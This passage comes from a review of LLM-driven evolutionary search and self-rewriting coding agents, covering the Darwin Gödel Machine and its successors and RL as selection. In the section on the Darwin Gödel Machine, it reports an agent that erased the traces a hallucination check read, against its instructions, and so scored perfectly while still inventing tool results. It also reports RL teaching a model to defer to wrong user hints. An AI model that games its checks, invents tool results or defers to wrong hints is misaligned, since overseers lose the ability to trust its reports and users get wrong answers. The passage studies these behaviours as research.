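In a typical run, about 30 percent of added lines had previously been deleted from the same lineage, usually about five iterations earlier. The researchers call this cycling. One example comes from the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. An edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, a later one restored the old line, and further edits deleted and restored it again.

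The main text describes the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix, the 30 percent also includes lines that return with different numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Exact repetition is therefore probably rarer. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is expected because the number of deleted lines that could return keeps growing.

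Selection may not be the cause, since the model in *Mutation Without Variation* also returned to earlier programs without any selection. The edit format matters too. On one contest problem, 20 percent of the changed lines were old lines with new numbers when a model wrote small edits, compared with 2 percent when the same model rewrote the whole program.

### Short lineages

The final best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, so most of the roughly 100 programs in a run were not among its ancestors.

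Chance alone would produce lineages of about this length. If each new program's parent were a random earlier program, the program from iteration *t* would be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t* edits from the start on average. The runs typically found their best program around iteration 75 on the mathematical tasks and 49 on the contest problems, for which the formula gives 4.9 and 4.5 edits. The runs therefore show little sign of long chains of improvements. But a language model can change a lot in one edit, and its prompt often contains programs other than the parent, so a program can inherit ideas that its recorded lineage doesn't show.

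The researchers also tested whether they could reproduce breakthroughs by taking 36 programs that had set a record and giving a model the same prompt ten times for each. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and they typically reached 76 percent of its score. The paper concludes that the gains are broadly reproducible. This seems too strong, because the parent program may already have scored more than 76 percent of the new record.

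### Tuning one program's constants

Since so many edits changed constants, the researchers tested how much tuning constants alone could improve programs. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned about six constants in each with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. With only 24 evaluations per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36.

Tuning matched or beat the best score of the whole evolutionary run for 13 of the 15 programs compared. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a single intermediate program gave 0.886.

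This suggests that late in a mathematical run, evolution often does what an ordinary tuning method could do with fewer evaluations. But earlier iterations had produced the programs that the researchers tuned, so the result doesn't show that evolution was unnecessary. The researchers also compared tuned intermediate programs with untuned final ones, which might have improved with tuning too.

### Many draws and the choice of the best

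A search can also reach a high score by making many attempts and keeping the best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs.

The number of runs changed which method looked best. On Cloudcast, a task about copying data between clouds, EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run (1.19) but the highest score for the best of 40 runs (1.82). AdaEvolve's score rose only from 1.50 to 1.59. Longer runs didn't always help. On a transaction-scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with about 40 iterations per run.

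If the evaluator gives a program the same score every time, the best of 40 programs is as good as its score, so there is no winner's curse for the program. But the score still overstates what the method will achieve in its next run.

The same group then compared these runs with a method that uses no evolution, in which a language model wrote 8,000 programs for each task independently from the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that equal numbers of programs don't mean equal computation. Because evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, each new program took about 23,000 to 34,000 tokens on average, depending on the method, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent program.

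They therefore gave both sides the same number of tokens, which allowed sampling about six times as many attempts, and removed programs that exploited the evaluator. The table shows how far the three evolutionary methods were ahead of independent sampling:

| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
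| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| PRISM (scheduling for language-model servers) | 0% | 0% |

Matching tokens only lowered evolution's average lead from 9 to 7 percent, although Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage largely vanishes under these conditions. The extra samples helped little because sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by between 0 and 3.6 percent. The evolutionary runs were still improving, so the researchers consider their leads lower bounds.

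A lead of a few percent can also matter. In circle packing, a 4 percent lead is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, more than 50 times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the best human result.

The lead also depends on the language model. The main experiments used gpt-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution was ahead by 30 percent on average on the other three tasks, and by 53 to 59 percent on Cloudcast.

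### Gains that shrink on a second test

The largest lead in the token comparison was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored five times as high as independent sampling. When the researchers reran AdaEvolve's best program, they found that it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Excluding such programs reduced the lead to 2 percent.

Gains made without cheating can also disappear on new tests. In the study of 121 runs, the contest problems had private held-out tests. In 9 of 30 cases, the final program did worse on these than the starting program, although its public score had risen. It did better in about as many cases, and in the rest nothing changed. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

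In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined searches for agent workflows that answer questions from a mathematics competition. The selected workflows lost more than 10 percent accuracy between the 2024 questions used to select them and the 2025 questions. The newer questions were probably harder, since a hand-designed majority vote also lost about 5 percent, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. Workflows from both independent sampling and evolution lost accuracy because both methods chose winners from a few noisy tests. When the researchers tested the winners ten times, the workflows from ShinkaEvolve and from independent sampling were about equally good.

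### When inheritance helps

Inheritance matters most when a good program needs several improvements that a model rarely makes all at once. Suppose it needs four, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. A program written from scratch must contain all four, which takes 1/*p*⁴ attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears needs 4/*p*. If an edit uses six times as many tokens as a fresh program, the costs are:

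| Chance of each improvement | Sampling: fresh programs needed | Inheritance: edits needed | Cost of the edits, in fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 8 | 48 |
| 1/5 | 625 | 20 | 120 |
| 1/20 | 160,000 | 80 | 480 |

Sampling takes less compute than inheritance when the model often gets everything right in one attempt, but far more when it doesn't. This assumes that every improvement raises the score by itself. The difference in compute could explain why evolution helps on a task with one model but hardly at all with another, though nobody has tested this explanation.

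The Heilbronn results fit this pattern. Oved and colleagues attribute the large lead there to a long path of improvements, on which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, passing on code also helped, even without selecting parents by score. Their method shows the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors. It reached 0.0365 on their version of the problem, the same as AlphaEvolve, while independent sampling reached 0.0334.

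With a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method with random earlier programs matched or beat it on six. Because of cost, ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem. Rewriting one problem so that the search covered more functions improved every method's result by more than any search method had gained on the old version.

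Evolutionary systems have also reached results that sampling did not. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, while both simpler methods reached only 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve, which also evolves programs, found only 402 with the $20 budget. The evolutionary system AIDE beat independent sampling in eight of ten machine-learning competitions with equal time limits.

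*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Each method's score was the number of logical qubits its best codes could hold, summed over eight settings. A genetic algorithm scored 1,037, evolution with a language model 704, and random search 299. The random search drew codes uniformly, so it doesn't show what repeated sampling from a language model would have achieved.

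*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) provides a more direct test. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. On circle packing and on a problem by Paul Erdős about overlapping functions, this gave better results than using the same number of model replies to edit the original program repeatedly. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, the two approaches did not differ significantly. The best circle packing appeared after only 14 rounds and beat the previous published record by less than 0.00000001.

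### Do good parts combine?

These results support the idea that improvements can accumulate within a lineage. They offer less support for the other half of the building-block hypothesis, that a population improves by combining good parts from different lineages.

Beck and colleagues tried several ways of combining programs and adding diversity in their method on the Erdős problem, including multiple parents, multiple programs in one prompt, and separate subpopulations. None helped significantly, and most made the results worse.

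Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search designs on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million model replies. Their baseline always edited the best program found so far. They repeatedly drew sets of baseline runs and counted how often each design beat them on at least seven of the 12 pairs. The full version of OpenEvolve, with islands and an archive, did so in 3 percent of draws. A design that edited a random earlier program in 20 percent of steps beat the baseline on at least seven pairs in 91 percent of draws, but its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the number of designs tested.

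Beck and colleagues' method closely resembles the random-mutation hill-climber that beat the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road. Language models may make crossover even less necessary, because a model can add a component it learned in training instead of taking one from a second parent. In the study of 121 runs, edits that added a new component beside an existing one were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of the best programs as among all edits.

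*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks and also found that success depends on building on good programs. The most successful models made frequent small improvements and stayed close to programs that already scored well. Weaker models moved further from such programs and had occasional breakthroughs followed by long periods without progress. The novelty of a model's programs did not predict its final result.

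Combination may still help when the evaluator shows which parts of a program work. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a system in which a language model merges partial bug fixes from several parents. The researchers counted a merger as successful if, for each parent, the child passed at least one test that only that parent had passed. They report that the system can produce such mergers. The child may still fail other tests that its parents passed, but it shows that parts from different parents can work together. In program repair, the list of passed tests shows what each parent can contribute, whereas a circle packing gets only a single number.

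## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In the searches described so far, people wrote the program that makes the edits, and it stayed the same throughout a run. Evolution can also act on that program. A coding agent is software that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Since the agent is itself code, it can edit itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* proposed an idealized version in 2003, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent because, for instance, the value of a new tool depends on how the language model will use it. Recent systems therefore judge each rewrite by its score on a benchmark.

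### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, presented the best-known of these systems, which they released in May of that year. It starts from one simple agent with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other displays files or overwrites them completely. The language model inside the agent never changes. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
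2. A separate language model reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a new tool.
3. The parent adds the improvement to its own code, which produces the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

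An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. In an invented archive of three agents, the chances would be:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |
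| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |

The best agent has already had many children, so the system usually picks the second-best, and the worst is chosen almost as often as the best. The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, doesn't measure how an agent differs from others. Two nearly identical agents both get the full bonus if they have no children. Broken children don't count toward *n*, so a parent whose edits usually fail keeps its weight and gets more attempts than one whose edits work.

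The researchers ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, where one run took about two weeks, the share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. The successful changes included a tool for replacing single passages instead of whole files, and a workflow in which the agent makes several attempts and another model chooses the best.

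The share of tasks solved rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. A winner's curse would produce such a difference, although the other tasks may also have been harder to improve on.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
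|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, the search gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-modification added the other 11. One reason may be that it produced more usable agents. In the full system, 51.3 percent of the children could edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made the edits. Over 80 iterations, this gave the search about 41 agents to choose from instead of 26.

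The version without an archive did worst, but it also had no selection by score, because it always continued from the latest working agent. The version that always edits the best agent is a fairer test of whether low scorers are worth keeping. It scored 10.3 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot, where 8 points is only four tasks out of 50. The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3, but they give just one figure for each altered version.

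### Why low scorers can be useful

The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A search that accepts only improvements would have discarded both. This problem arises with deceptive fitness functions, where a search must pass through worse solutions to reach the best one.

In an experiment published in 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They scored each network by how close its robot was to the exit when time ran out. Their harder maze had dead ends near the exit, while the correct route first led away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore scored higher than one that had covered half of the correct route.

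As an alternative, they tried *novelty search*, which ignores the distance to the exit and rewards robots for ending up where others have not. If *x* is a robot's final position and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the *k* nearest final positions in the population and an archive of earlier robots, its novelty is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

The first robot to reach a dead end gets a high score. After many others have ended up there, the average distance is close to zero, and selection favors robots that go somewhere else. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selection by distance to the exit solved it in 3 of 40.

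But this success depended on the maze being enclosed. A robot in a closed maze eventually runs out of new places to reach other than the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering ever further outside, and novelty search was no longer significantly better than selection by distance. Novelty alone gives little guidance in a large space where most new things are useless. The space of possible programs is like this, because a coding agent can fail in endlessly many different ways.

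*Quality-diversity search* is a compromise that looks for good solutions of many different kinds. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced one such method, MAP-Elites, in 2015. It uses a grid of traits, as AlphaEvolve does. In the maze, each cell of the grid could be a region of the floor. A robot in a far corner would then keep its place even though robots near the exit score higher, but a better robot in the same corner would replace it.

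The number of cells grows quickly with the number of traits. With ten ranges per trait, two traits give 100 cells and six give a million. If a run produced 80 agents, nearly every agent would be alone in its cell in the larger grid and would face hardly any competition. Designers therefore have to guess in advance which few traits matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this choice by keeping every working agent and spreading its attempts among them, but its rule doesn't ensure that the agents differ.

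### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce invented tool use. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result. The researchers tested every agent on three tasks and scored it from 0 to 2, based on whether it invented tool use and whether it used real tools throughout. They distinguished invented from real tool use by checking traces that the agent's own code left behind.

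One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It no longer left the traces that the check relied on, so the check found nothing wrong, but the model could still invent results. The agent made this change even though its instructions prohibited it. Selecting the highest-scoring agent would have meant choosing this one over the agent with the second-highest score, 1.67, which had made real progress. That agent's ancestors had first improved the recording of tool use and then tried different remedies, such as deleting reports of tools that had not run.

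The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. They report that this kind of exploit, which they call objective hacking, was more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no counts. Hiding the code didn't prevent the exploit here, because the agent could still change what the check read. Eurisko's heuristic H59 could claim false credit for a similar reason. Traces recorded outside the agent's code would have been harder to remove.

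Because an archive preserves every step of a lineage, researchers can trace an exploit to the edit that introduced it and continue from an ancestor without it. They still have to find the exploit themselves, which in this case required reading the code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a good coding score as a sign that an agent will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which first appeared in October 2025, reports that the two often don't match. An agent that solves many tasks may produce descendants that perform poorly, while a lower-scoring agent may produce descendants that perform well.

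The paper therefore proposes judging an agent by its *clade*, the agent and all its descendants. Cattle breeders have long judged bulls similarly, by their daughters' milk. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the test results so far.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the formulas. The system counts the successes $n_s^C$ and failures $n_f^C$ of the whole clade, draws a random success rate from the distribution

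$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\ \kappa(1+n_f^C)\big),$$

and makes the agent with the highest draw the next parent. The constant κ controls how much the draws vary. Clades with few results vary more, so they still get a chance.

Take two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own results | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Descendants' results | 20 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Whole clade | 32 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

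With κ = 1, a draw based on the agents' own results would favor A about 90 percent of the time, while a draw based on their clades favors B almost every time. The clade also provides five times as many test results, which reduces noise. But an agent without descendants can be judged only by its own score.

The system also decides whether to test an existing agent or create a new one. It creates a new one only if the total number of test results, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents in the tree. With a power of 0.6, 1,000 test results allow about 63 agents. The system runs most of its tests on promising agents, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine runs at least a fixed set on every new agent.

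According to the paper, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot with less computing time. It evolved one agent using the small model GPT-5-mini. With the larger GPT-5, that agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks. The paper calls this result "human-level", but the comparison is with human-designed agents, not human programmers.

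A later test partly supports the claim about mismatched scores. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took four groups of four evolved agents, let each agent produce three children by the same procedure, and checked whose children improved most on average. The highest-scoring agent was not the best parent in any group. The selection rules of three existing methods picked the best parent 9 and 18 percent of the time in the two customer-service groups, and 56 and 60 percent of the time in the two coding groups. A random choice would pick it 25 percent of the time. Existing scores may thus be a better guide when the task resembles editing an agent, but with four groups and three children per agent, chance could easily have affected the result.

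Clade scores offer no protection against exploits. If an agent's descendants inherit its exploit, they all get high scores, and the clade looks excellent.

### Learning from other lineages

The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 keeps this selection method but changes what an agent sees before it edits itself. In the earlier systems, an edit starts from one failed attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues added two kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two tasks and looks for a common weakness. In the other, it compares its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task. It then tries to work out what the other agent did better and adapt that to its own code, rather than copying the other agent's code as crossover would.

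Their argument for this is that comparisons narrow down the possible causes of a failure. In their model, an agent has many features, some of them faulty, and solves a task only if all the features the task needs are correct. Suppose that a fifth of all features are faulty and a task needs five. After a failure, each of the five has a 30 percent chance of being faulty. If a comparison with another agent rules out three of them, the chance rises to 56 percent for each of the remaining two. Liu and colleagues found faster improvement with such comparisons in simulations, but they assumed that comparisons make successful repairs more likely, so the simulations can't show that this is true of real agents.

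The benchmark results are better evidence. On Polyglot, an agent that used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. With the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evolved agent reached 96.9 percent. One of the Polyglot scores in the paper's comparison comes from only 60 of the 225 tasks, so not all the figures are directly comparable.

### Hyperagents

Judging agents by their descendants helps find ones that are good at self-improvement. Another approach is to let the self-improvement procedure evolve as well. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes, and the agents couldn't edit them. Fixed instructions can work for coding, where a better programmer is also better at rewriting itself. But an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at changing its own code.

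*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) combined two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part. The archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then evolved agents for two other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward, while in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs:

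| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The researchers point out that the starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time, so much of the rise to 0.71 could come from learning the format. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either task, but they did at least as well without anyone adapting them.

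Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by having them improve a task agent on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 iterations and could not change itself. The median gain from the starting meta agent was zero. Meta agents from the earlier hyperagent runs produced substantial gains, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced hardly any. The successful ones had evolved aids such as a lasting memory and a record of past results, which are useful for improving almost any agent.

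The researchers chose which agents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, giving less weight to improvements that came many generations later, which resembles selection by clade. They caution that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, since the language model, the tasks and the tests stayed fixed.

### Do the gains last?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also outperformed the starting agent in some settings they had not evolved in. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it solved 59.5 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot solved only 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. With two other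 language models, it was 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points ahead of the starting agent on Polyglot, or about three tasks out of 225.

Wang and colleagues examined this question more systematically in November 2026. They evolved 16 agents, one for each combination of four methods (including hyperagents), two agent designs (MiniSWE and Codex) and two benchmarks. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, which tests customer service, and Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. Each agent attempted every task eight times. The researchers measured reliability, the share of attempts that succeeded, and coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once.

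Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 cases and coverage in 10. These are the results for hyperagents, in percentage points compared with the starting agent. The last two columns show how the same agents did on a different benchmark of the same general kind:

| Benchmark and agent | Reliability | Coverage | Tasks gained / lost | Reliability elsewhere | Coverage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, MiniSWE | +5.2 | +3.1 | 13 / 10 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
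| τ³-Banking, Codex | +6.6 | +9.3 | 11 / 2 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | +1.8 | −1.1 | 3 / 4 | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | +2.7 | −3.4 | 2 / 5 | +3.1 | +6.2 |

The banking gains came mostly from tasks the search had used. On its 50 training tasks, reliability rose by about 7 points with MiniSWE and 8 with Codex. On the 27 tasks kept for testing, reliability hardly changed with MiniSWE and rose by about 2 points with Codex. Results on other benchmarks were mixed across all four methods. Coverage fell for seven of the eight agents evolved on banking but rose for seven of the eight evolved on Terminal-Bench. Reliability rose in only 7 of the 16 cases, and most of the more reliable agents also cost more per attempt.

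All 16 agents lost some tasks that the starting agent had solved, but this alone doesn't show that evolution damaged them. An agent that solves a task 10 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each make eight attempts at 20 such tasks, the second will on average appear to gain about five tasks and lose about five.

The search itself also involves luck. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven methods many times each, 1,030 runs in total, including two of the four methods that Wang and colleagues tested. In published comparisons, new methods typically led their strongest competitor by 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs per method. With one run each, the best of four methods came out on top only 33 percent of the time, compared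 with 25 percent for a random guess. Wang and colleagues tested each agent eight times, but each of their 16 cases was a single evolutionary run, so their results are better evidence for the general pattern than for which method is best.

An earlier comparison of the same four methods, *RSIHub* (2026), gives an idea of the uncertainty. In it, both hyperagents and a method called A-Evolve improved the Codex agent by 1.1 points, or one task out of 89. In Wang and colleagues' results for Codex on Terminal-Bench, hyperagents gained 2.7 points and A-Evolve lost 2.0.

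The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench are too large to explain by noise of this size, but large gains can have simple causes. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the starting agent's instructions typically reproduced 90 percent of the gain. Often the sentence told the agent to use the only answer format that the grader accepted. After they repaired the graders, the typical gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. They didn't examine the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its better editing tool is a real improvement. But it was an obvious improvement to make, because the starting agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it.

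The language model also limits what a better agent design can achieve. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) evolved agents for text-based games without changing the language model. Scores rose by 39 points on the fairly easy BabyAI but did not rise on the much harder NetHack, where the model made too little progress for the scores to guide selection.

When useful changes do exist, selection may still miss them. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of instructions for an agent and tested each one 16 times per task. Some were truly better than others. But in a similar collection, common selection methods picked the better of two candidates only 45 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. This is another reason to keep archives, since a candidate that gets an unlucky score remains available. Wang and colleagues compared the methods' own rules for keeping candidates with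 a stricter rule that required a higher average score and few lost tasks. The original rules kept the best candidate in 15 of 16 cases, and the stricter rule kept it in only 6.

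## Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies as selection on language models

Training adjusts the weights of the language model itself, which the self-rewriting agents left unchanged. Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies are two training methods that can use the same score, called a reward. In reinforcement learning, one model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In evolution strategies, the branch that Rechenberg and Schwefel developed, the population consists of slightly altered copies of the model. Both methods can change traits that the reward doesn't directly measure, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

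### A model's answers as a population

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights so that answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

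Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat every pair of a prompt and an answer as a type in a population. Its share is the probability that the model produces it. Its reproductive success, ω, is that probability after an update divided by the probability before. If an update raises an answer's probability from 2 to 3 percent, ω is 1.5. The average of ω is always 1, so the Price equation needs no division:

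$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathrm{E}(\omega\,\Delta s)$$

Here *s* measures the trait in one answer, and *T* is its average over all the model's answers. If the trait depends only on the text of the answer, the second term is zero, because updating the model doesn't change the trait of a given text. The term can be nonzero for traits inside the model, since an update may change how the model represents the same text.

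Their toy experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality score, and better answers were more likely to earn a reward. Some answers also carried a trait that never affected the reward but was correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

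If half of all answers carry the trait and its underlying correlation with quality is 0.5, training until the model always gives the best of the 16 answers will raise the trait's share to about 83 percent. Removing the trait would not have lowered the reward.

### Copied hints

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. The prompt contained a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer followed the hint. In different runs, the hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and a control group trained without hints.

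The test of how much the model deferred to hints used 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is the rate at which the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it, minus the rate when the hint recommended another wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

The outcome depended on how useful the hints had been in training. The table compares it with the average reward for copying every hint and for guessing at random:

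| Correct hints in training | Reward for copying | Reward for guessing | Deference to wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | Almost total |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | Almost total |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 | Almost total |

If the model can't yet do the arithmetic, copying hints yields more reward than guessing when the hints are right more than a quarter of the time. A model that could solve 60 percent of the questions would lose reward by copying hints that are right half the time. The small model presumably learned to copy before it learned to calculate. The test hints were worded differently from the training hints, so the copying didn't depend on particular sentences.

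Soubki and colleagues call copying a hitchhiker because the reward doesn't explicitly target it. In the stricter biological sense it isn't one, because copying a good hint itself helps get the right answer. The trait in the toy experiment is a hitchhiker in the strict sense. The distinction matters when removing a trait, because training will keep restoring one that earns reward.

The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that show an unwanted trait. In the hint task, the penalty would have to be large. Suppose an answer that repeats a wrong hint loses λ points. If hints are right half the time, copying scores 0.5 − 0.5λ on average and guessing scores 0.25 − 0.125λ, so guessing does better only if λ is above 0.67. If hints are right 90 percent of the time, λ must be above 8.7, because the penalty rarely applies. Changing the training data might be easier, since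 hints that were right 25 percent of the time produced hardly any deference.

### What the covariance can and can't predict

For every update, the researchers estimated the covariance between ω and the trait from about a thousand sampled answers to each version of the test questions. They summed these estimates over the 100 updates and compared the total with the change they measured directly. At the end of training, the two differed by less than 0.033 in every condition, averaged over three runs.

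They did the same for features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion weights, while training it on mathematical word problems. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. They tracked 15 features. Before training, five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers, five the strongest negative ones, and five almost none. Training changed only layers after the one they measured, so the same text always produced the same feature values and the second term of the equation was zero. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

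These close matches show that a manageable number of sampled answers is enough to estimate the covariance, so the method could help developers monitor a trait during training and find the updates that changed it. The matches don't test whether the equation is true, because it is an identity.

It can't be used to forecast those changes, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. The initial correlations are not enough, as the internal features show. Features with positive correlations generally rose and those with negative ones generally fell, but most of this movement stopped after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

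Both models were also small, and freezing the layers in which a trait is measured may be impractical in ordinary training. Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as one cause of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces broader bad behavior. Their experiments make this plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Selection on a cloud of weights

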